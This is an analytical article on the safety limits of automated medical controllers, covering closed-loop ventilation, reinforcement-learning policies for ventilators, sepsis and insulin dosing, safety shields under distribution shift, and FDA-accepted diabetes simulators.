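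The software changes PEEP by at most 1 cmH2O every six minutes. It increases support according to the ARDS Network's guidance on pairing PEEP with oxygen, and reduces it according to the "open lung" approach, which is meant to keep reopened lung from collapsing again.

If a sensor signal is unreliable for 30 seconds, the controls that depend on it freeze and an alarm sounds. Minute volume stays at its last valid setting, or rises to 100% of normal if that setting was lower. This minimum makes sense because a low setting is safe only while the device can check that carbon dioxide isn't building up.

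One optional feature can raise PEEP above the usual range. If a passive patient's saturation stays low after two automatic increases in PEEP, the ventilator can perform a recruitment manoeuvre, raising PEEP to 40 cmH2O for 20 seconds. It suppresses all patient alarms during the manoeuvre. The feature is off by default, which seems right given the 2017 trial, although that trial used a longer manoeuvre.

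Hamilton Medical also excludes patients who weigh under 7 kg or have a leaking airway from the mode. Clinicians must not automate PEEP or oxygen if the oximeter reading differs from a blood test by more than 5 percentage points.

### Better numbers, same outcomes

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (March 2026) reports on ACTiVE, the largest trial of the mode, with 1,201 adults in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units. The main measure was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 with the automatic mode and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that could easily be chance. About 37% of patients died within 28 days in both groups.

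The automatic mode did keep patients in better ranges. The Bottom Line reports that 27% of patients in the automatic group spent time in a "critical" zone, compared with 45% in the conventional group. But these figures came from only 13% of patients, and experts had defined the zones. Severe low oxygen was also less common (16% against 21%), but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

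The automatic mode was compared with a high standard of care, because expert staff carefully managed the conventional group's ventilation at 6 to 8 ml/kg. The mode might help patients more in a hospital with fewer specialists. The trial was designed to detect a benefit, and it excluded people with severe obesity, neuromuscular disease and some lung conditions, so The Bottom Line's conclusion that it establishes the safety of automatic modes is too strong. A smaller crossover trial gave each patient three hours of each method. According to *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, the automatic mode reduced the energy delivered to the lungs in passive patients, but not across the whole group.

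European hospitals already use INTELLiVENT-ASV, and some patients in the ACTiVE trial were on it before they were assigned to a group. Its status in the United States in 2026 is unclear. FDA has cleared the HAMILTON-C6 ventilator and, in a clearance republished by Innolitics, ASV, the simpler mode from which INTELLiVENT-ASV was developed. The maker described ASV as equivalent to existing ventilators except for its closed-loop controller. Neither clearance establishes that American hospitals may use INTELLiVENT-ASV.

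### Learning settings from hospital records

Learned ventilator policies are still research systems, and most recommend settings to a doctor instead of controlling the machine. VentAI, which Peine and colleagues published in 2021, used reinforcement learning on hospital records to choose tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepVent, which was rewarded for 90-day survival and for improvement in vital signs during treatment. Its algorithm gives pessimistic scores to actions missing from the records. The paper reports that DeepVent's recommendations stayed within safe ranges and outperformed doctors, but the comparison with doctors is an estimate from past records.

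IntelliLung, a European Union project, extends this work to six settings: mode, breathing rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and oxygen. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) describes the system, which the team developed with intensive-care doctors. The 2025 version used records from 12,572 patients, covering about 1.25 million hours of ventilation.

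### What the reward counts

Part of the reward is based on ventilator-free days. Papernotes' *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, a third-party summary of the 2026 version, gives the formula as

$\text{VFD} = a \times \max\left(0,\ \min(t_r, 30) - t_v\right)$

where $a$ is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, $t_v$ is the number of days on the ventilator, and $t_r$ is the day on which the patient needs the tube again, if that happens. A patient who comes off after five days and stays off scores 25. If the tube goes back in on day 12, the score is 7. A patient who dies scores 0, but so does one who survives and is still on the ventilator at day 30. Most patients would probably not consider those outcomes equal.

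The other main part is a score for keeping the patient in safe ranges. Specialists from several hospitals used the Delphi method to choose seven measures and their weights: blood pH, carbon dioxide, blood pressure, heart rate and three measures of oxygen. In each hour, the patient's score is

$r_{\text{range}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_i w_i}$

where $w_i$ is the weight of measure $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the measure is in range and 0 if it isn't.

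Safe ranges work better when combined with ventilator-free days than with survival. In the 2025 version, the values that the software learned from ventilator-free days and safe ranges had a correlation of 0.37 with time in the safe ranges. With survival instead of ventilator-free days, the correlation fell to 0.04, so the ranges had almost no effect on the learned values.

A serious flaw in the range score is that it ignores how far a value is outside its range. pH accounts for 2 of the 12 points. Suppose its lower limit is 7.30 and everything else is in range. A patient with a pH of 7.29 scores 10/12, and so does one with a pH of 6.7, which is usually fatal. Once pH has left its range, the score gives the software no incentive to stop it falling further. There is a separate penalty for the ventilator-free days lost if the patient dies, but the software has to learn the link between very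 low pH and death from noisy records. Error grids rate larger dangers as worse, and the same specialists could have done this for pH by rating several bands.

The score also counts oxygen three times, as saturation measured in a blood sample, as saturation measured through the skin, and as the pressure of oxygen in the blood. All three usually improve when the ventilator supplies more oxygen, so a policy can easily raise its score that way. None of the seven measures reflects how hard the ventilator is stretching the lungs. A policy that gave breaths of 12 ml/kg could therefore get full marks for the hour, much as the large-breath patients in 2000 had better oxygen levels.

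### When past practice becomes the envelope

The researchers divided each setting into ranges that clinicians had defined, such as 6–7 ml/kg for tidal volume. This gave 26,880 possible combinations, and they kept only the 1,870 that appeared in the records.

That looks like a drastic safety filter, but most of the cut probably has nothing to do with safety. The published ranges reproduce the total if "not applicable" counts as an extra choice for both tidal volume and driving pressure:

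$2 \times 7 \times 10 \times 8 \times 6 \times 4 = 26{,}880$

The numbers are how many choices there are for mode, rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and oxygen. A clinician sets either the volume or the driving pressure, depending on the mode, so most of these combinations are impossible. There are 7 × 9 × 6 × 4 = 1,512 possible combinations in volume mode and 7 × 7 × 6 × 4 = 1,176 in pressure mode, or 2,688 in total. If these include all 1,870 recorded combinations, the records ruled out only 818, about 30% of the possible combinations. Papernotes gives different figures for the 2026 version, with 18,144 combinations at the start and 6.9% left at the end.

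Treating the missing combinations as unsafe bases the limits on clinicians' habits, and habits in ventilation are often poor. A survey of intensive care units in 50 countries, published in 2016, found that fewer than two-thirds of patients with ARDS received a tidal volume of 8 ml/kg or less. The project's ranges for tidal volume go up to 11–12 ml/kg, and the published code keeps any combination that appears even once in 1.25 million hours of records, so a single bad decision or typing error is enough to make a combination permissible.

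The list is also the same for every patient. High PEEP with 100% oxygen may be right for someone with severe ARDS, but because it appears in that person's records, it is also on the list for a patient with healthy lungs. In the terms used earlier, the list is a single set $A$ of permitted actions rather than a set $A(s)$ that depends on the patient's state.

Limits based on past records can also rule out safe settings. A combination of settings may be missing from the records because it is new or because nobody happened to need it. Software trained on records from the 1990s, when large breaths were standard, might have ruled out some of the gentler settings that later saved lives.

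There is still a good case for the restriction. If nobody has tried a combination, the records contain no evidence of what it does, and the software has to guess. Reinforcement learning then looks for the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick the guesses that are too optimistic. The IntelliLung results fit this pattern:

| Policy (2025 version) | Similarity to clinicians' choices (higher is closer) | Estimated value (higher is better) |
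|---|---|---|
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |
| Clinicians | not applicable | −8.83 |

The policy with the best estimate is also the furthest from what clinicians did, so its estimate deserves the least trust. Yousuf and colleagues favour HybridIQL, which has a lower estimate but stays close to the recorded treatment. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2025) takes a related approach and attaches a measure of confidence to each recommendation, so that the software can be more cautious in unfamiliar situations. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) tests policies on simulated patients.

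Staying close to the records is therefore a sensible way to avoid unknown dangers, but it does not protect against known dangers that clinicians routinely accept. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their software may recommend unsafe settings if the records contain them. They plan to work with clinicians to identify unsafe patterns and to add limits from ventilation guidelines.

### From a range back to a number

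A ventilator needs an exact setting, so if the software chooses a range, someone has to turn it into a number. This step can undo the restriction to approved ranges. For example, the top range for PEEP runs from 20 to 50 cmH2O. If nearly all the recorded values in it were between 20 and 24, the software learned what happens at those pressures. Taking the midpoint would set PEEP at 35, which few if any of those patients received, even though the range itself was approved.

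This can also happen with less extreme numbers, because six individually ordinary settings may form a combination that nobody used. Yousuf and colleagues tested the effect by sorting HybridIQL's exact recommendations into ranges and converting them back to exact values. Similarity to clinicians' choices fell from −0.38 to −36 with the most common value in each range, −619 with the mean, and −2,453 with a random value. Papernotes reports a much smaller spread for the 2026 version, from −0.62 for the most common value to −1.26 for a random one. The order is the same, but the size of the problem evidently depends on how the researchers measure similarity.

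A doctor given a range can use judgement to choose within it, though Yousuf and colleagues warn that showing only a range may steer doctors towards a poor choice. They instead have the software recommend exact numbers for every setting except the mode. This removes the need to convert a range into a number, but a list of 1,870 permitted combinations no longer applies. HybridIQL's training keeps it near past practice but doesn't guarantee that every recommendation will stay near it. A hard limit on the final number, such as 8 ml/kg for a patient with ARDS, would work with either method.

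## Does a learned controller stay inside the limits it was taught?

In simulation, learned controllers often break the limits they were taught. In a 2026 benchmark on virtual diabetes patients, seven learned policies met their safety targets on the patient they trained on but missed them on new patients. How well a limit holds depends on whether engineers put it in the reward, the training procedure, or a separate check that runs alongside the finished policy.

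### Penalty, constraint and shield

A penalty subtracts points from the reward whenever the policy takes a dangerous action. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid the action, because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the penalty. Suppose survival earns 100 points, death loses 100 and a dangerous action loses 30. If the software estimates that the action raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points, taking it still increases the expected reward, and the estimate may be wrong.

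Constrained training keeps danger separate from the reward. Each action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $R$ and also incurs a cost $C$, and the software looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later events count less. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Many algorithms solve it by raising the weight of a penalty while the cost is above $d$ and lowering it when the cost is below.

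If training succeeds, the average cost stays within the limit. But with a limit of 1, a policy with a cost of 0 for 99 patients and 100 for the hundredth still passes. The average also covers only the patients in the training environment. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, 2026) adapts this average-cost method to insulin, alongside a stricter method that applies a safety condition at every step. Both methods build the limit into training, so they still depend on the patient responding as the simulator did.

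A shield leaves the policy alone and checks each action before the device carries it out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect shield as a function $\phi$ that turns a proposed action into a permitted one:

$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$

$A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the actions that keep the patient in the safe set. A patient who starts in that set never leaves it, whatever the policy proposes, and the shield changes an action only when it falls outside $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The propofol safety layer can only approximate this, because calculating $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ requires knowing how a particular patient will respond.

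Engineers can also exclude dangerous actions from the choices available to a controller. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, collected 376,310 decisions about insulin infusions in intensive care and discarded any that changed the rate by more than 5.5 units an hour. Their policies can change the rate by at most 5 units an hour at each decision, and training can't override that limit. It doesn't cap the total rate, though, so three increases in a row could add 15 units an hour.

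### A penalty for four hazards

The AI Clinician, from Imperial College London, is the best-documented test of a penalty. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis (organ failure caused by an infection). Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients and rewarded it for patient survival at 90 days.

Yan Jia, a safety engineer, noticed that no hard-coded rule stopped the software from giving obviously dangerous advice (University of York, *Rewards and reprimands*, 2022). Festor, Jia and colleagues then defined four hazards using expert opinion and the medical literature (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022). In the table, central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

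| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 decisions (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor (over 0.65 micrograms/kg/min) | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| Mean arterial pressure 55 or below, central venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
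| Mean arterial pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, more than 10 litres of excess fluid | Maximum fluid (over 240 ml an hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The researchers subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the records matched one of these hazards, then retrained the policy. They chose 30 by trial and error, as a penalty large enough to change the policy's behaviour. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous choices in 984,269 decisions. The original policy made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, about 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original policy. The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may have been counted under two hazards, but a difference of exactly 1,000 looks like an error.

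A 6% fall is small for actions that the team considered obviously dangerous. One reason may be that the AI Clinician gives the same advice to every patient in a given state. It sorts all patients into 750 states, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. If one state includes patients with blood pressures of 52 and 60, the penalty applies to some of them, but the advice can't differ. The engineer had identified a missing rule, but the team added a penalty instead. A separate rule that checked each patient's actual blood pressure could have blocked all 18,929 remaining choices.

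Festor and colleagues estimate that the penalty reduced performance only slightly. The retrained policy scored 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians, and the harsher reward would lower the score even if patients did equally well. But these scores are estimates from past records, which the AI Clinician divides into four-hour blocks. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* tested the use of such blocks on virtual diabetes patients. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated the data, yet estimates from records in two- or four-hour blocks were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results the policies achieved. The paper also reviewed 50 medical studies and found that 45 relied on past records alone.

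### Why clinicians took the hazardous action

When blood pressure was very low, clinicians took the "hazardous" action 53.7% of the time (first row of the table). Either treatment in these intensive care units was often unsafe, or the scenario left out something the clinicians knew.

Festor and colleagues found signs of missing context. The untreated patients were less likely to be sedated and tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Their doctors may have chosen to tolerate low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably near the end of life, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single blood-pressure target for everyone with sepsis increasingly looks inappropriate. But time pressure and short staffing could also explain some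 untreated cases, and those would be failures of care.

The way researchers prepare records may also contribute. Suppose a patient's pressure drops at 3:50 and a nurse starts a vasopressor at 4:05. If the software divides the record at 4:00, the low pressure and the treatment fall into different blocks, and the patient can look untreated in the first. In intensive care records of insulin infusions, dividing time into blocks reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the glucose readings and the dose changes that followed them. Festor and colleagues don't report a similar check for blood pressure.

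Missing context seems to be the better explanation for many of these cases, since the untreated patients were less ill. That doesn't prove it was safe to leave them untreated, because the researchers didn't compare patients' outcomes after "safe" and "unsafe" decisions.

The retrained policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, probably to avoid the penalty for untreated low blood pressure. This is an improvement for patients whom clinicians had neglected, but it gives patients who were coping well a risky drug with little benefit. Both count as progress in the 12% reduction. Specialists could have reviewed a sample of the 15,630 cases before anyone attached a penalty to them, and then added severity of illness to the scenario. In a later experiment, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, an independent panel of intensive care doctors checked the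 scenarios, though the researchers accept that critics could still call the definitions subjective.

### Eight algorithms meet new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng presented the benchmark, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested eight constrained-training algorithms on virtual children, adolescents and adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. The policies recommended boluses and meals, while background insulin stayed fixed.

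The researchers trained each policy on one virtual patient, then tested it on nine others from the same group. The patients differed in traits the policies couldn't observe directly, such as how strongly they responded to insulin. A difference between the patients or conditions in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83–89% of the time on the training patient but only 74–78% on new patients, a drop of between 8 and 13 percentage points each. All seven met the researchers' two targets on the training patient, more than 80% of time in range and a clinical risk score below 5, but missed both on new patients. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed on its training patient, with only 37% of time in range.

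Training on a single patient was meant to represent scarce data, and it makes this a harsh test. A manufacturer could train on hundreds of virtual patients, and the gap might then be much smaller. The result still shows that satisfying the constraint in training is no evidence that the controller will satisfy it for patients outside the training set.

Better training can reduce failures too. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes an algorithm that returns to the last safe policy whenever an update reduces the time that glucose spends in a healthy range. In simulation, its failure rate was 0.38% for adults and 1.42% for adolescents, compared with 2.79% and 4.93% for a standard algorithm. The adolescent rate, about one in 70, is still too high to use the controller without further protection at run time.

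### How the insulin shield works

Kwon, Lamp and Feng added a shield to the trained policies without retraining them. At each five-minute step, the policy assigns a probability to every combination of bolus and meal size. What the shield does next depends on current glucose:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours rescue carbohydrate, for example 15 grams, and penalises every insulin dose. This step uses no forecast.
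2. From 60 up to 80 mg/dL, it turns forecasting off and mostly leaves the choice to the policy.
3. At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the boluses that the policy rates most likely, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.

If no forecast crosses a threshold, the policy's probabilities stay the same, except that a fixed rule makes larger boluses less likely when glucose is between 70 and 180.

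Low glucose is defined as below 70 mg/dL, so the threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL for forecasting errors. The threshold of 60 is just above 54, where severe low glucose begins, and it works even if the forecasts are useless.

The gap between the thresholds includes readings such as 65 mg/dL, which are already low. It exists because, in testing, small forecast errors near the boundary made the shield overreact and recommend sugar repeatedly. Turning the forecast off prevented this. The simulator partly covered the gap by blocking any bolus when the glucose reading was below 70, but a real device would need its own rule. Omnipod 5 can pause insulin based on a forecast at any glucose level, which is probably acceptable because an unnecessary pause does less harm than repeated doses of sugar.

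### Discouraged but not forbidden

The shield doesn't remove a dangerous action. It adds a negative number $\beta$ to the logarithm of the action's probability and rescales, so that

$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta}$

The researchers tried −5, −10 and −15 and chose whichever worked best for each algorithm on validation data. Suppose the policy has only two options, one dangerous and one safe. The table shows the probability of the dangerous one after the shield has acted:

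| Probability before the shield | $\beta = -5$ | $\beta = -10$ | $\beta = -15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.45% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% | 0.03% |

The protection is therefore weakest when the policy most strongly favors the dangerous action. A penalty of minus infinity would rule that action out, but the researchers preferred a finite one so that every action keeps some probability, which is useful if the forecast is wrong or every option looks bad.

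The shield also has a problem when it penalises every pair it has checked, because the penalties shift probability towards boluses that the policy rated less likely and that the shield never forecast. The rule against larger boluses covers some of these cases, but only with another finite penalty.

### What the shield improved

In type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that improved most, CPO and PPO-Lag. In type 1, the changes ranged from a very small loss to a gain of 8 points. In type 2 without a pump, time in range rose somewhat with every algorithm, but glucose became more variable with three of them.

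Kwon, Lamp and Feng also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, forces a rescue meal below 70, and forces a correction dose above 250 if little insulin is still active. These are the results for CPO and PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes:

| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, none | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
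| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, forecasting | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, forecasting | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

With all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules left fewer low-glucose events than the forecasting shield, and low glucose is the more urgent danger. The fixed rules therefore worked better for an engineer who has to meet an absolute limit on low glucose, although the forecasting shield was clearly better on time in range. The researchers conclude that fixed rules trade one danger for another, but some of the high readings under those rules may come from the forced meals, which a designer could change while keeping the block on insulin.

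The forecasting shield was active in 28–34% of decisions for the seven competent policies. Because it affects so much of the dosing, it needs as much testing as the policy. It also can't correct a bad policy, because it only adjusts the probabilities the policy supplies. For example, PCPO's time in range stayed below 50% with the shield on.

### When the forecast is wrong

The shield's safety proof assumes that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the forecast period. If the shield requires every forecast to stay above $70 + \varepsilon$, then actual glucose after a permitted action stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For example, if the forecast minimum is 80 and the forecast is never more than 10 too high, the true minimum is at least 70.

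The theorem's guarantee applies to one decision at a time, so with $\alpha$ at 1% and 288 decisions a day, almost three permitted actions a day could still be followed by low glucose. The guarantee does not cover penalised actions that the policy takes anyway.

The more serious trouble is the margin of 10 mg/dL. The researchers based it on a typical forecasting error of 4.4. In a separate test on unseen data, after the forecaster had adapted to each patient, the average error was much larger in some groups:

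| | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error is larger than the margin. If the lowest forecast for a child with type 1 diabetes is 85, the shield permits the dose, but an overestimate of 30 would put the true minimum at 55. The averages include underestimates, which are harmless here, but the theorem concerns the largest overestimate in the whole period, which can easily exceed the average. The proof is correct, but its condition probably fails for the patients who need the shield most.

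Distribution shift can make the policy and the shield fail together because both learned from the same family of simulated patients. A patient unusual enough to mislead one may well mislead the other. Both also receive the time and size of the next scheduled meal from the simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. The stop at 60 mg/dL is more robust because it needs only a working sensor.

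One remedy is to let the margin grow with the forecaster's recent errors. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses conformal calibration, which records past errors and sets the margin so that only a chosen small share of them would have exceeded it. The controller forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes. A dose passes if the weighted average of the forecast, minus the margin, is at least 120 mg/dL and glucose isn't forecast to fall too fast. If a dose fails, the software searches for the largest smaller dose that passes, and gives no dose if it finds none.

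This is a better idea than a fixed 10, but the results are weaker than the method suggests. The three virtual adults spent an average of 6.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL, above the international target of less than 4%. A thirty-minute forecast is too short to show most of the effect of a dose that acts for hours. When glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is most likely to stack corrections, the software skips the forecast check and relies on fixed caps. The test for falling glucose, perhaps because of a misprint, adds the margin instead of subtracting it, so greater uncertainty makes a dose easier to approve. The evidence that the method works on new patients comes from one adult, whose time below 70 is 3.8% in the text and 1.68% in the table.

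Another remedy is to keep re-estimating how the system responds. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does this in simulated tasks where hidden properties such as friction or gravity change. Its shield infers the new conditions from recent experience and allows for its own uncertainty when it filters actions. The paper also proves a bound on the average cost rate that depends on the shield's prediction errors. This bound is useful, but like the guarantees from constrained training, it applies to averages. A learned shield can guarantee that each action is safe only if its predictions are accurate enough for the patient wearing the device.

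## How is an envelope tested before and in patients?

If engineers cap an insulin pump at 2 units an hour, they can run it on a bench for a month to check that it never delivers more. They can't learn from this test whether that cap is safe for a small child. FDA uses "verification" for showing that a device meets its specifications and "validation" for showing that the specified design meets users' needs, so a device can pass verification while enforcing the wrong limit.

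Verification is mostly ordinary engineering. Testers check the sensor, the pump and the algorithm separately and then together. They also trigger each fallback mode to see whether it works and whether users can do the tasks it leaves to them. Validation depends on how patients respond, and until someone has worn the device, testers have to predict those responses with a model of the patient.

### The simulator that replaced animal trials

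In January 2008, FDA accepted a computer simulator built by researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal trials for some insulin treatments, including closed-loop controllers. It contained 300 virtual patients, with 100 each of adults, adolescents and children (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). Each virtual patient is a list of numbers for traits such as how fast the stomach empties and how strongly insulin acts. The program puts these numbers into shared equations that track glucose and insulin through the body. A developer can connect a controller, schedule a meal and see what happens.

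Some of the numbers had a weak basis. In 2008, the developers had reliable data on how these traits vary together only for adults without diabetes. They kept that variation and shifted some of the averages to represent type 1 diabetes. They then adjusted the adult data to create virtual children and adolescents, assuming that children were more sensitive to insulin than adults and that adolescents were less sensitive.

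Trials of closed-loop systems later found much more frequent low glucose in real patients than in virtual ones, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* also gives this as the reason for the simulator's 2013 revision. The main fault was in how the equations handled insulin at low glucose. In people with type 1 diabetes, insulin's effect on glucose uptake grows once glucose falls below a certain level, and the 2008 equations left this out. The revised equation for uptake is

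$U = \frac{\left[V_0 + V_x X\,(1 + r\cdot\text{risk})\right] G}{K + G}$

where $X$ is the action of insulin, $G$ is the glucose in the tissues, and $V_0$, $V_x$, $K$ and $r$ are constants for each patient. The risk term is zero at the patient's usual glucose level or above, grows as blood glucose falls, and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. If $r\cdot\text{risk}$ reaches 0.5, for example, the insulin already in the body acts 50% more strongly just when the patient can least afford it. The developers also added glucagon, which raises glucose.

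The developers checked the new term on 32 people whose glucose researchers had deliberately lowered to 50 mg/dL. A simple version of the model, fitted to each person's readings down to 60 mg/dL, predicted lower values than the researchers then measured. The developers had expected an error in this direction because the simple version left out the body's defences against low glucose, but the test couldn't show whether the new term was the right size.

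### What this means for limits tuned in simulation

The 2008 simulator predicted too little low glucose, the danger most insulin limits exist to prevent. Suppose a developer loosens a cap until virtual patients are just under the consensus limit of 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL. If real patients spend twice as long there, the cap is too loose, and the simulation won't show it. Comparisons between two designs are probably more reliable, since the same error affects both. But the value of a limit needs a margin for the simulator's error, and only patient data can show how large that margin should be.

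The simulator was also valid for fewer scenarios than many users assumed. Dalla Man and colleagues write that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions only for scenarios with a single meal. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that insulin sensitivity didn't change during the day, so the same meal gave an identical glucose curve at breakfast, lunch or dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, extended the range to a single day, which still excludes a week with a fever.

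The 2013 version also discards the roughly 5% of virtual patients whose traits are furthest from the average. The sensible aim was to remove physiologically impossible people, but some real patients are that unusual, and they are the ones most likely to reach a limit.

Researchers who train controllers by reinforcement learning often use Simglucose, a free copy of the FDA-accepted simulator with 30 virtual patients. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tested its controller on 20 of them and cited FDA's approval of the simulator as a reason to trust the results. Simglucose's documentation describes it as a copy of the 2008 version, which underestimated low glucose. FDA accepted the original for a stated purpose, and that acceptance doesn't extend to every controller that someone trains in a copy.

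### How a simulator earns trust

FDA asks manufacturers to justify a model for its "context of use", the specific question the model will help answer. For details, it refers them to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Under this standard, the evidence a model needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulator that helps engineers choose between two prototypes for a closely supervised trial needs less evidence than one that replaces the trial.

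Engineers check that the software solves the model's equations accurately. They compare the model's predictions with experimental or patient data that nobody used to build it. They also check whether those comparisons are relevant to the planned use, since accurate predictions of glucose after breakfast may be little evidence that the model is accurate during exercise. The 2008 simulator could have solved its equations flawlessly and still underestimated low glucose, because the equations described the patient incorrectly.

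FDA also expects the model used to evaluate a controller to generally differ from the one used to design it. The evaluation model should include more of the body and more kinds of disturbance than the design model, which can be simple. Testing a controller only on its design model doesn't show how it handles patients who don't fit that model's assumptions. The test of the learned insulin shield had a similar weakness, because the shield's forecaster was trained in the same simulator used for the test.

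### From equations to animals

The cheapest test is mathematical analysis. Suppose a controller gives a drug that raises blood pressure. It assumes that one extra unit raises the pressure by $a$, and at each step it tries to close the whole gap $e$ between the measured pressure and the target. If one unit really raises the pressure by $b$, the next gap is

$e_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right) e$

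If $b$ equals $a$, the gap closes in one step. In a patient who responds 1.5 times as strongly as assumed, the pressure overshoots by half the gap each time and soon settles. At twice the assumed response, the pressure swings between two values forever, and above that the swings grow. Engineers call this a gain margin of 2. The real margin is smaller because the formula ignores the delay before the drug acts.

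In fully virtual testing, software simulates the patient, sensor, controller and pump, so engineers can run thousands of scenarios, including equipment failures. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real device to a simulated patient in real time, which can expose hardware faults that a simulated pump doesn't have. The connecting equipment adds its own delays, which could hide a fault in the device or make one appear where none exists, so FDA wants manufacturers to measure them.

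Animal studies are for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies can't answer. The manufacturer has to explain why the species is a reasonable stand-in for people and how its response to the treatment differs from theirs. FDA supports replacing animal studies where another method is good enough, as happened with the insulin simulator. FDA's guidance gives no specific recommendations for clinical studies of these devices because the devices vary so much.

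### Designing the worst case

FDA recommends that manufacturers use a structured method to design stress tests and run them on the finished device. Difficult cases often come from combinations of errors that are harmless alone. In a hypothetical example, a controller aims for a glucose of 110 mg/dL and assumes that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The patient's true glucose is 150.

| What goes wrong | Dose (units) | Resulting glucose (mg/dL) |
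|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 110 |
| Sensor reads 180 | 1.4 | 80 |
| Patient is 30% more sensitive to insulin | 0.8 | 98 |
| Both | 1.4 | 59 |

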